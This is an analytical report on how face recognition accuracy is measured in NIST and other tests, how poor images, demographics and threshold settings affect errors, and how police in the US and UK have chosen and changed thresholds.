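Most NIST tests begin after somebody has taken a photograph. Two other official programmes came closer to the conditions in which cameras film people.

NIST's Face in Video Evaluation, published in 2017, tested 36 prototype algorithms from 16 developers on video of people who were not posing. The testers had 109 hours of footage, including passengers at a boarding gate and spectators at a sports venue, and searched it against portrait galleries of up to 48,000 people. At the boarding gate, where everyone walked towards the camera through a narrow space, the best algorithm identified 94.4% of people. At the sports venue, leading algorithms identified between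 36% and 87%, depending on where the camera was.

The 2017 algorithms are long out of date, so these rates do not describe current products. The effect of camera position has probably changed less, since a camera mounted too high still films the tops of heads. Grother lists a newer track, Face in Video 2024, among NIST's current benchmarks. It covers one-to-many searches on people who are not cooperating with the camera.

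The US Department of Homeland Security has run its Biometric Technology Rallies at a test facility in Maryland since 2018. These scenario tests use a mock checkpoint and cameras supplied by vendors, so the department can count people the camera failed to photograph as well as those the algorithm failed to match.

The 2020 rally tested face recognition on 582 volunteers, with and without masks, using 60 combinations of camera and matching algorithm. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93% of the volunteers and the best identified nearly everyone. With masks, the median fell to about 77% and the best to about 96%. An operator who bought an average combination expecting the best result would have failed to recognise about 23% of masked travellers, instead of 4%. The rally is closer to airport conditions than a test on archived photographs is, but its volunteers knew what the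 cameras were for and walked up to them willingly, so it did not test how well ceiling cameras in a shop identify people.

### The 2019 demographic report

In December 2019 NIST published a study of how face recognition error rates differ by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

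False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good application photographs, one-to-one false positives were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Some algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data plays a part. In one-to-many searches of US mugshots, false positives were highest for Black women, though the best algorithms had no measurable gap.

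Photograph quality affected how much miss rates differed between groups. Misses were so rare with application photographs that NIST found the differences hard to measure. With the poorer border photographs, misses were more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A test on good photographs can therefore fail to show a difference that appears in use.

Raw comparisons between groups are hard to interpret because the groups may also differ in age and in the quality of their photographs. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex on mugshot searches, therefore describes three experiments that each isolate one demographic factor. It reports errors both with a threshold and with candidates ranked without one.

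NIST now publishes such figures continuously. Its current one-to-many demographic test searches 858,098 visa-like photographs against a gallery of about 350,000 adults photographed at the border, in eight groups by sex and region of birth. NIST cites one false positive identification rate (FPIR) that is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and another that is about 19 times higher for West African women. It also cites an algorithm for which no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

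The makeup of the gallery explains only a little of the largest gap. The gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false positives grew in proportion to those numbers, the rates would differ by a factor of about 3.4, not 200. The gallery holds only 10,675 West African women, so by the same reasoning their rate should have been lower than that of Eastern European women. Most of both gaps must come from differences in how well the algorithms distinguish people within each group. An operator who looks beyond the overall score can avoid much of the problem by choosing a different algorithm.

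### Do the scores describe street use?

In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, argue against using benchmark scores as high as 99.95% to predict performance on a rainy street or in a crowded stadium. They accept that benchmarks are valuable for tracking progress.

They object mainly to the photographs. Street cameras film people in sunglasses or masks, in uneven light, at an angle and in motion. They credit NIST with adding webcam photographs, which they put at 14% of its data, but consider these still too unlike surveillance footage. They also argue that galleries of 12 million are too small to represent searches across hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, and that test populations leave out people whom the police scan. They cite a National Physical Laboratory test of live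 cameras that had too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12.

They also cite an independent review of live trials by London's Metropolitan Police, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. That is alarming, but it does not show that the laboratory figure of 99.95% was mistaken, because the two figures measure different things. The share of matches that are correct depends on the base rate, meaning how many of the people scanned are actually on the watchlist. If a camera scanned 100,000 people, the FPIR would be only 0.034% even if all 34 other matches were false.

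The objection about size is strong for search engines that collect faces from the web. It is weaker for the UK's national police gallery, which has 16 to 19 million images and is close in size to NIST's largest test, and for live-camera watchlists, which are far smaller. The objection about age has more support. NIST's current demographic test includes only adults, and its other results suggest that young faces are difficult to match. Grother reports that, in a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs, an early 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had been in their early teens when their gallery photographs were taken ten years earlier.

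Much of the criticism of the test photographs already appears in NIST's own publications. NIST cautioned in 2020 that its low error rates came mainly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy would decline in other conditions. It reports profile, webcam, border and kiosk results separately, so readers can see that they are worse. People are usually misled later, when somebody quotes the best number without saying which category it came from.

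Vendors have an obvious reason to emphasize favorable results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of the latest one-to-many test, including what it called the "two most operationally significant", mugshot and visa-border searches. The announcement reports a cut of more than 40% in visa-border errors since the company's 2025 entry but gives no error rates, and it does not mention kiosk or profile results by name. The two chosen categories may well be the most significant for a border agency, but they are far from the most significant for an officer with a still from a shop's ceiling camera.

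The trade press is often more careful, but people can still easily repeat a single figure without its context. The 2023 report on Idemia's 99.88% named the category and the size of the gallery. A year later, ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) led with NEC's miss rate of 0.15%. A reader who remembers this only as "99.85% accurate" doesn't know which photographs and gallery the test used, or what the false positive rate was.

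Publishing results by category does not fully answer the Oxford researchers, however. A person at a kiosk stands within arm's reach of the camera, and no row of the main one-to-many table represents a blurred face filmed from above. An operator can use the harder categories to reject algorithms that do badly on them, but they don't provide an error rate for street footage. IDEMIA nevertheless tells customers in its announcement that a top-tier fairness result means they can be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations, while Grother says the same benchmarks are not a certification.

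## How much does accuracy fall on poor photographs?

Researchers have measured the effect of poor photographs by damaging good ones, so that they know who is in each picture and exactly what is wrong with it. In these experiments, accuracy changes little at first and then falls sharply. Bhatta and colleagues found this pattern in one-to-many matching when they blurred or shrank the images. When they shrank the probe images to 28 × 28 pixels, one algorithm put the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women, although every woman had a photograph in the gallery.

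### An experiment with synthetic faces

Cuellar and colleagues used computer-generated faces because real photographs seldom have only one fault. A dark CCTV still is usually blurred as well, and researchers can't change the angle of the head in thousands of old photographs. They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, an image generator, labelled them by sex and race with another program, and removed the images of children. Each run used a gallery of 167 faces, with a racial mix close to that of the United States, and 167 probe images, of which 83 showed someone in the gallery and 84 did not. They repeated the run 256 times with new samples.

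The algorithm was ArcFace, a widely used open-source model, at the threshold its developers recommend. It returned every gallery face that passed. The researchers damaged the probes in five ways, one at a time:

| Fault | Levels | Effect on misses | Effect on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Shrunk to between 64% and 1% of the original size, then enlarged again | Among the largest increases | Fell as the damage increased |
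| Motion blur | Five strengths of sideways smear | Among the largest increases | Fell as the damage increased |
| Head pose | Five steps in each direction | Large increase | Lower than for other faults |
| Contrast | Pixel values multiplied by 0.25 to 4 | Smaller increase | Many at low contrast |
| Brightness | 25 to 100 added to pixel values that run from 0 to 255 | Smaller increase | Many at high brightness |

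False positives were generally most common near the original image quality. Cuellar and colleagues explain that a sharp picture gets higher similarity scores against everyone, including strangers, and that degrading it removes these chance resemblances. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. In their discussion, they write that both error rates rise as images get worse, but in their results this is true only of some faults, such as overexposure, and not of blur or low resolution. Overexposure may raise both rates because a washed-out face keeps few of the details that distinguish one person from another.

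Black women had the highest false positive rates under many of the conditions, and White men often had the lowest. These gaps narrowed as the images got worse, but the gaps in false negative rates widened, with Black and Asian women missed most often.

Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even on the worst images and for the worst-affected groups. They compare a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition with 0.1% for fingerprints and 1.01% for firearms. This comparison favors face recognition too much, because the 0.0001% is a rate that NIST fixes in advance for one-to-one tests on good photographs, not a measured result. If every comparison in a search of 16 million photographs had that false positive rate, the search would return about 16 false matches. The experiment's gallery of 167 faces is too small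 to show what happens at that scale.

### A line-up of look-alikes

Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, made the task harder in a different way, by copying the police line-up, in which a witness looks at a suspect and five people of similar appearance. The probe was an unposed picture like one a CCTV camera might record. The line-up held one posed photograph of the same person and five of other people, whom the algorithm had chosen as the most similar in the collection. An answer counted as correct if the right person scored highest, so guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

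On a collection of about 450,000 real photographs, ArcFace was right in 82.7% of line-ups and an older algorithm, FaceNet, in 73.1%. Earlier tests had reported accuracy of 95% to 99% for both. Norman and colleagues then tested the effect of specific problems using 200,000 synthetic images of 8,000 invented people. When dark glasses or masks, a turned head and low light were combined, FaceNet's accuracy fell to 63.1% and ArcFace's fell from 95.6% to 88.4%. Low light alone made almost no difference to either.

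Poor photographs explain only part of the gap between these figures and the earlier 95% to 99%. When the researchers replaced the five closest look-alikes with less similar faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% on the same kind of probe. The test with close look-alikes is more realistic for police work, because a search of millions of photographs fills the top of the candidate list with look-alikes. But the right person was always in the line-up, so the experiment does not measure how often a search returns a match when the right person is absent.

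FaceNet dates from 2015 and ArcFace from 2019, and developers have since trained algorithms specifically to cope with poor images. Bhatta (2025) compared four algorithms on blurred and shrunken probes, using the pattern of results to judge whether the person was in the gallery. With FaceNet, the judgement was close to random. ArcFace did better, though its accuracy also fell considerably, and two newer algorithms, AdaFace and TransFace, did better still. The newer algorithms are not better at every task, however. In the 2023 experiments by Bhatta and colleagues, blur affected AdaFace in one-to-many searches in much the same way as it affected ArcFace. In tests by Pangelinan and colleagues, AdaFace failed on 14 × 14 pixel images at every threshold.

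### Misses or false matches?

These experiments seem to disagree about whether poor photographs cause false matches. Cuellar and colleagues found fewer false positives when photographs were blurred. Bhatta and colleagues wrote that blur can "significantly increase the false positive identification rate", although they also found that similarity scores between photographs of different people hardly changed.

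Most of the disagreement comes from using one name for two different errors. In an invented example, the right person scores 0.70 on a good photograph and the closest stranger scores 0.35. Blur lowers the right person's score to 0.30 and leaves the stranger's at 0.35. With a threshold of 0.50, the system returns nobody, which is a miss. Without a threshold, the stranger comes first, which Bhatta and colleagues count as a false positive. The stranger matches the probe no better than before, but an officer who reads the candidate list sees the wrong face at the top.

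Poor quality therefore mainly causes misses when the threshold stays where it was. It also causes false matches when the operator uses no threshold, or lowers the threshold to recover the misses. The main results fit this account:

| Experiment | Damage | Algorithm and setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuellar | Blur or low resolution | ArcFace, developers' threshold | More misses, fewer false positives |
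| Bhatta and colleagues | Strong blur | ArcFace, no threshold | Wrong person first in over 1% of searches for women |
| Bhatta and colleagues | 28 × 28 pixels | ArcFace, no threshold | Wrong person first in over 10% of searches for women |
| Pangelinan and colleagues | 14 × 14 pixels | AdaFace, threshold set on good photographs | About 99% of mated searches return nobody; almost no false positives |
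| Pangelinan and colleagues | 14 × 14 pixels | AdaFace, lowered threshold | About a third of non-mated searches return someone |

There are exceptions, which depend on the fault in the photograph and the algorithm. Cuellar and colleagues found many false positives in pale, low-contrast pictures at an unchanged threshold, and Grother's examples include a tiny face that received a high similarity score when compared with a different person. An operator cannot rule out such errors without testing its own algorithm on the kind of images it uses.

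The effects of faults in a photograph also add up. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, a 2024 experiment, found that drawing sunglasses on a sharp portrait lowered the scores about as much as noticeable blur. With both sunglasses and blur, AdaFace put the wrong person first for 4.5% of White women.

Some experiments cannot answer this question because they set a new threshold for each type of image. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tests eight systems, including a commercial one that forensic examiners use, on material ranging from passport pictures to CCTV stills and video. For each type, it sets the threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people matches falsely. This is a fair way to compare systems and groups of people, but it holds the overall false match rate constant. Worse images can then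 only show up as misses, faces the software fails to process, or differences between groups. If a police force uses one threshold for every picture, its false match rate may change with image quality.

Synthetic faces are better for showing the direction of an effect than for measuring its size. They let a researcher change the blur and nothing else, which no collection of real footage allows, but the error rates may not carry over to real people. In the line-up experiment, ArcFace scored 95.6% on synthetic faces and 82.7% on real ones, a larger difference than glasses, masks or turned heads produced. Norman and colleagues made the synthetic results match the real ones only by adjusting the damage to the images, which requires real photographs for comparison. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that a generator may produce a narrower range of faces than a real population has. If so, the faces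 would resemble each other too much and the false positive rate would be too high.

Real photographs with artificial damage are also simpler than real surveillance images, which combine blur with turned heads, covered faces, expressions and bad light, as Pangelinan and colleagues point out. Bhatta and colleagues located and straightened the faces before damaging them, whereas a working system may fail to find the face at all. Both simplifications probably make accuracy look higher than it would be on street footage.

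### What police submit

Police have sometimes searched with images worse than any in these experiments, because the images did not show the suspect's face. In April 2017 a shop camera in New York filmed someone apparently stealing beer. The face was partly hidden and badly pixelated, and the police department's search returned no useful matches. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the department searched with sharp photographs of Harrelson instead. Detectives picked a person from the new candidate list, and police eventually arrested someone for petty theft.

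The first search failed in the way the experiments would predict. The second used a good picture of Harrelson in place of the bad picture of the person in the shop, so its similarity scores measure how much somebody looks like Harrelson. How those scores relate to the person in the shop depends entirely on the detective's impression of a pixelated face.

New York police presentations from 2018 also describe detectives editing photographs. They replaced an open mouth with closed lips from a photograph of a male model, pasted open eyes over closed ones, mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and merged photographs of two people who looked alike. Cuellar and colleagues cite a similar case in which an officer pasted features from sharp pictures onto a poor photograph of a suspect before the search. The algorithm cannot distinguish the original parts of a face from the added ones, so a high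 score may reflect the lips or eyes of somebody who had nothing to do with the crime.

At least half a dozen US police departments also allowed searches with sketches based on a witness's description. In 2013 Klum, Han and colleagues tried this with a Cognitec algorithm and a gallery of 10,000 photographs. The right person appeared among the top 200 candidates in only 4.1% to 6.7% of searches. NIST got better results in 2014, but its artist had drawn the sketches while looking at the photographs themselves, and the best algorithm still left the right person out of the top 50 in 73% of searches. Algorithms have improved greatly since then, but they cannot recover details that the witness forgot or the artist guessed.

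### Why 2% is not an accuracy rate

Police Scotland ran 4,006 searches in the year to March 2024 and recorded 81 positive matches, or 2.02%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. The total combines two databases with different algorithms and purposes. The Police National Database produced 57 matches in 3,813 searches (1.5%), and the Child Abuse Image Database, which helps police identify victims and offenders in abuse images, produced 24 in 193 (12.4%).

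The match rate of 1.5% does not show how often the system was wrong, because nobody knows how many of the people in the 3,813 probes had a photograph in the gallery. If only 57 did, a perfect algorithm would have produced the same 57 matches. If half did, the searches found only about 3% of the people they could have found. The count also omits false positives, which the force did not record, and a "positive match" is a lead that a person accepted, possibly wrongly.

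The review did find a serious problem with the photographs in the gallery. A software fault had saved custody images below the recommended minimum of 20 kilobytes, and further compression had made them worse. As a result, a "sizeable portion" of the custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 could not be searched in the national database. The review warns against trying to reverse the compression, because an image that is only partly restored may be unreliable.

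An unsearchable custody photograph causes an error that no setting can correct. The officer has reason to expect a match because police have photographed the person, but the search is in effect non-mated, with no photograph of that person to find, so any face it returns is wrong. The miss may be permanent because the database cannot store an unmatched probe and search it again when new photographs arrive.

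Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate to the images. Poor images probably did lower the rate, but the review could not measure by how much. To find out, Police Scotland would need to know how many of its unsuccessful searches were for people with damaged custody photographs. It could estimate this by searching for people it had already identified by other means.

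### Photographs taken on officers' phones

Police increasingly take the probe image themselves. US immigration agents use Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that scans the face of a person they meet and searches several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion article critical of the app, describes its use in Minnesota, where the government sent thousands of agents in early 2026. The technology came from border control, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025).

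Its use may soon spread well beyond federal agents. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to offer potentially more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app for checking immigration status. Some local police already had access by June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

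London's Metropolitan Police announced in November 2026 that 100 officers were trying out face recognition on their mobile devices. The trial will last six months, according to the campaign group Privacy International (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026), another campaign group, objects that officers can scan people without their consent. The devices compare each picture with about one million custody photographs, according to *Facial recognition* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

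A phone picture should usually be better than a CCTV still, because the officer stands close, can ask the person to face the camera, and can retake a blurred picture. The National Physical Laboratory's photographers did the same, so its results for phone pictures may be a reasonable guide when the person cooperates in good light, but they are a poor guide when the person turns away at night. Results from border cameras have the same limit, because travellers normally expect to be photographed and look ahead.

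False positives can still happen with better pictures, and many of the people officers stop may not be in the gallery. At NIST's usual target, an FPIR of 0.3%, about three in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery would return a wrong identity. Retaking the picture reduces misses, but each new picture is another chance for a stranger's photograph to score above the threshold. An officer who keeps taking pictures until the phone shows a match therefore gets a higher false positive rate than the test measured. The increase is hard to predict, because several pictures of one face tend to produce similar scores.

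### Rejecting poor images

An operator can try to screen out bad photographs before searching. Quality software gives a face image a score that predicts how useful it will be for recognition. ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for face image quality, covers an overall score and separate measures of faults such as blur, uneven light and a turned head. A photographer can use the separate measures to correct the fault and retake the picture. A CCTV still usually can't be retaken, so the operator can only decide whether to search with it.

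NIST tests how well image-quality software predicts misses by discarding the lowest-scored photographs in stages and checking how quickly the miss rate falls. Good software gives low scores only to the photographs that would have caused misses. Discarding those photographs does not guarantee fewer false positives, which in some experiments are most common among the good images that remain.

The results of Pangelinan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effects of banning the very worst images. Suppose that a police force runs 10,000 searches with faces of 14 × 14 pixels, at the lowered threshold, and that 500 of the people are in the gallery. The searches would put the right person first for about 210 to 270 of those 500, and would return the wrong person about 3,400 times. Rejecting all of these images would lose one correct lead for every 12 to 16 wrong ones it prevented. If half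 of the people were in the gallery, there would be roughly as many right leads as wrong ones, and a force investigating a murder might well want to keep using such images.

King (2023), a co-author of several of these experiments, similarly distinguishes cases by the seriousness of the offence, and asks for stronger safeguards on the images that police search with for low-level crimes. Bhatta and colleagues recommend that each operator find a quality limit by testing its algorithm on damaged versions of its own photographs, since software can easily estimate blur and resolution.

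A high threshold has much the same effect as a quality limit. At the original threshold in the same experiment, almost all searches with the smallest faces returned an empty list, so rejecting those images would lose almost no results. But an officer who gets an empty list may think the suspect is not in the database, whereas one whose photograph is rejected knows that it was too poor to tell.

Pangelinan and colleagues propose another way to handle poor images. They run each search through ten separately trained versions of an algorithm and accept the top face only if all ten rank it first. With 14 × 14 pixel faces and a gallery of 25,852 photographs, this method accepted 33% of the mated searches and 1.6% of the non-mated ones, compared with 64% and 35% for the lowered threshold. When all ten versions ranked the same face first in a mated search, it was the right person's at least 97% of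 the time.

The method needs no threshold, so nobody has to know in advance how bad the photographs will be. On good photographs it did worse than a threshold, accepting 6.1% of non-mated searches compared with the threshold's 0.2%. It also remains unproven on national galleries, where ten algorithms would have many more chances to return the same look-alike.

Quality scores also miss some problems. The sunglasses in the 2024 experiment left the rest of the portrait sharp, so a check for only blur and resolution would have passed it. A quality score doesn't measure whether the face belongs to the suspect, either. A publicity photograph of Woody Harrelson would pass easily, and a blurred still might pass after a detective had pasted in somebody else's eyes. To keep such images out, an operator needs a rule about where a probe image comes from and how it has been altered.

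## Who sets the threshold, and what have operators chosen?

A face recognition vendor usually supplies a default threshold, and the police force that runs the system can keep it, change it or remove it. Police in the United States and Britain have sometimes used a lower threshold than the vendor or their national leaders recommended, mainly because a higher one gave them fewer leads.

### Amazon Rekognition and the 80% default

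Amazon Rekognition is a cloud service that compares faces and scores each pair from 0 to 100. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested it at the default threshold of 80. The ACLU compared public photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that Rekognition matched 28 of the 535 members to somebody else's arrest photograph. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress.

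If none of the 535 members had a photograph in the gallery, the 28 false matches amount to an FPIR of 5.2%. Amazon's best-known police customer, a county sheriff's office in Oregon, had about 300,000 photographs, twelve times as many as the test gallery. By the simple formula for gallery size, the same threshold would return a wrong person in nearly half of the office's searches for people not in its gallery, though the formula probably overstates the increase.

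Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined*, the company said 80% was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but that it advised police to use at least 95%. It raised that figure almost immediately. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) shows Amazon recommending 99% where highly accurate matches are important and calling the 80% default wrong for public safety.

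The ACLU answered that customers were never asked what they wanted Rekognition for and that all of them got the same 80% default. Amazon's website also showed an 80% threshold in an example of verifying users by their faces. The group called the product "dangerous out of the box" but added that a better threshold would not remove its main objection, because accurate face recognition also lets a government track protesters and immigrants.

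Amazon was right that a test at an 80% threshold does not show what happens at 99%. In January 2019 its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, published its own evidence in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Its staff had compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million images and found no false positives at 99%. But the post gives no miss rate for that test, so a police force could not use it to judge whether 99% was workable.

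### The sheriff who used no threshold

The customer in Oregon was the Washington County Sheriff's Office. In November 2017, its system returned up to five faces that scored above 50%, according to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017). By early 2019, the office no longer used that limit. A spokesperson told Gizmodo: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

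Chris Adzima, the analyst who built the system, told the Washington Post that when a search returned nothing, deputies wondered whether they had made a mistake. He therefore made the system show five faces every time and hid the scores, according to the Post's report, published in the Daily Herald as *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. Deputies then saw five faces even for a suspect who had never been in the county jail, and could not tell when all five had scored badly.

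The office said in its defence that it treated the results only as leads, never as matches, and that its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its training slides also showed a correct identification that had scored 96.03%, which Amazon's recommended threshold of 99% would have hidden. This single example doesn't show how many correct identifications fall between 96% and 99%.

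The office logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018. One detective, who had run several dozen, found them helpful about 75% of the time. Nobody can check that figure against outcomes, because deputies did not have to mention face recognition in their arrest reports. A public records request produced only nine case reports that mentioned it.

The ACLU's setting was therefore stricter than the one Amazon's known police customer used. The comparison is not exact, because a deputy looked at the sheriff's results, while the ACLU counted raw results. Amazon had dismissed the ACLU's test as unlike proper police use, but the sheriff's use was further from Amazon's advice than the test was.

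### What Amazon changed

Amazon mostly changed its advice. *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog, shows that the advice was inconsistent. In January 2019 Amazon told police to use a 99% confidence threshold. When Gizmodo reported the sheriff's practice days later, an Amazon executive defended it by saying that people reviewed every lead, and a company spokesperson praised police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon then published policy guidelines that again recommended 99%.

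Amazon did not enforce the 99% threshold. It told Gizmodo that a police force that ignored the threshold was not using Rekognition irresponsibly, and declined to say whether it tracked its customers' thresholds. After questions from the Washington Post, it added to its guidelines that officers should review all matches themselves before detaining anyone.

In June 2020, during national protests against police violence, Amazon stopped selling its face comparison technology to police for a year. It extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021). The terms AWS published in May 2026 still include the pause, which covers face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations but not searches for missing people. After a US Justice Department disclosure about the FBI and Rekognition, Computer Weekly quoted an Amazon spokesperson who said that nothing in the disclosure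 showed a breach of the pause, since many Rekognition features do not compare faces.

The 2026 terms also contain general rules for law enforcement agencies. A trained person must make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses face recognition. These rules set no minimum threshold. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, an October 2024 guide, says customers choose the threshold themselves. It suggests that they collect pairs of their own images, label each pair as a match or not, and try different thresholds until they are satisfied with the results. It mentions 95 as an example for checking identities and 80 for sorting photographs and videos.

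That is better advice than a single number, because it uses the customer's own images. But a test on pairs of images can make a threshold look safer than it is for a search. The guide reports that an outside laboratory tested Rekognition at a threshold of 95 on sharp, well-lit photographs and found a false match rate of at most 0.00012% in any demographic group. If every comparison in a search of 300,000 mugshots carried that risk, about 30% of searches for people who aren't in the database would return at least one false match.

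### A month at a higher threshold

In Britain, the threshold for the Police National Database was decided nationally. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes the decision using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the country.

In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the database's algorithm was biased. A National Physical Laboratory review for the Home Office had found that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%.

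Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads. According to the council's documents, they said a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The following month the council's order was reversed. The public learned about the bias only in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's later test. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

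The police argue that the leads are valuable. Forces use the database to look for suspects in serious crimes, and a search that returns nobody gives them no lead to follow. The Home Office says that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, objected that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights and pointed out that wrong matches waste police time. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, called for timely publication of research on such risks.

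The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence of safety. Forces made more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024, and nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a wrong match. But the critics' case is also incomplete, because if the higher threshold mainly removed correct matches, it seriously hindered investigations rather than just inconveniencing the police.

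### What did the police lose?

In the laboratory's later test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered TPIR by only about 7 percentage points, but in the field, three quarters of the searches that had returned a candidate no longer did.

This difference has two possible explanations, and both may be true. Most of the lost results may have been false matches, which a higher threshold is supposed to remove. The police's photographs may also score much lower than the laboratory's sharp ones, so that the higher threshold removed many correct matches too.

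The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It assumes, for simplicity, that every result at the higher threshold included the right person. The first row also assumes that the two thresholds were 0.80 and 0.90, which the police have not confirmed. All figures except those in the last column are per 100 searches.

| Assumption | Right person returned, lower threshold | Only wrong people returned, lower threshold | Right person returned, higher threshold | Correct results lost |
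|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police images score like the test images | 15 | 41 | 14 | 7% |
| Half of the results were right | 28 | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| All of the results were right | 56 | 0 | 14 | 75% |

The forces' complaint looks weak in the first row, where the police gave up one correct result to avoid 41 wrong ones, but strong in the last row, where they gave up 42 correct results and avoided no wrong ones.

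The first row requires an FPIR of about 48% at the lower threshold, compared with 2.7% in the laboratory's test. The much larger national gallery could explain the difference. The last row requires three quarters of the correct results to have scored between the two thresholds. Poor images could cause this, as the experiments with shrunken faces showed.

Scottish records are some evidence for the first row. In the year to March 2024, before the change, Police Scotland recorded a positive match in only 1.5% of its searches of the same database. If 56% of those searches returned someone, officers accepted a match in about one in 37 of the searches that returned someone. This evidence is not conclusive, because Scottish searches may be unusual and officers may have overlooked or rejected some of the right people.

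The published figures cannot show which row is closest to the truth, but the police could find out. They could repeat searches from old cases in which other evidence had established who the suspect was, and count how often each threshold returned the right person. They could also look at the candidates that officers had accepted and count how many scored between the two thresholds. Either count would have been a better basis for the decision than the fall from 56% to 14%, which does not separate right results from wrong ones.

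### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office plans to replace the algorithm with one from Idemia, a French company, as part of a new national matching service. It chose the new algorithm in an open competition that included accuracy tests, and the National Physical Laboratory then evaluated it. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test the new algorithm early in 2026 and start using it that year.

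A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports only that there are settings at which the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between demographic groups. The spokesperson left out the settings, which were the subject of the dispute over the old algorithm.

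The evaluation will inform the recommended settings for the new service. After that, the police can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy", so forces could again ask for a lower threshold if they find that the recommended one gives them too few leads. A better algorithm should make this less tempting, but how much less will depend on how well it performs on the photographs that police actually submit.

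### Live cameras in London and Cardiff

A live camera system needs a threshold because nobody could review a candidate list for every passer-by. A false alert can have immediate consequences. The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who said he was detained for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use NEC's NeoFace algorithm, which has a default threshold of 0.60. Mansfield tested it for the National Physical Laboratory with 405 volunteers (*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, 2023). The volunteers walked through the crowd at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The testers later ran the recorded video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' pictures added.

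This design combines a real street with known identities, while most tests can have only one or the other. Conditions were still fairly easy, because the weather was bright on all five days and the testers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the cameras.

All results in the table use the same face detection settings. The last column applies Mansfield's estimates for a watchlist of 10,000 to a crowd of 35,000, about the number of people who passed the cameras on one of the days in Oxford Street.

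| Threshold | People on the watchlist recognised (TPIR) | FPIR, watchlist of 178,000 | False alerts in a day, watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 2 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 2 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | about 5 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | about 9 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | about 23 |

At a threshold of 0.56, false positives affected 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White volunteers, a statistically significant difference. At 0.60 and above, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Mansfield therefore recommended 0.60 or above "where operationally possible".

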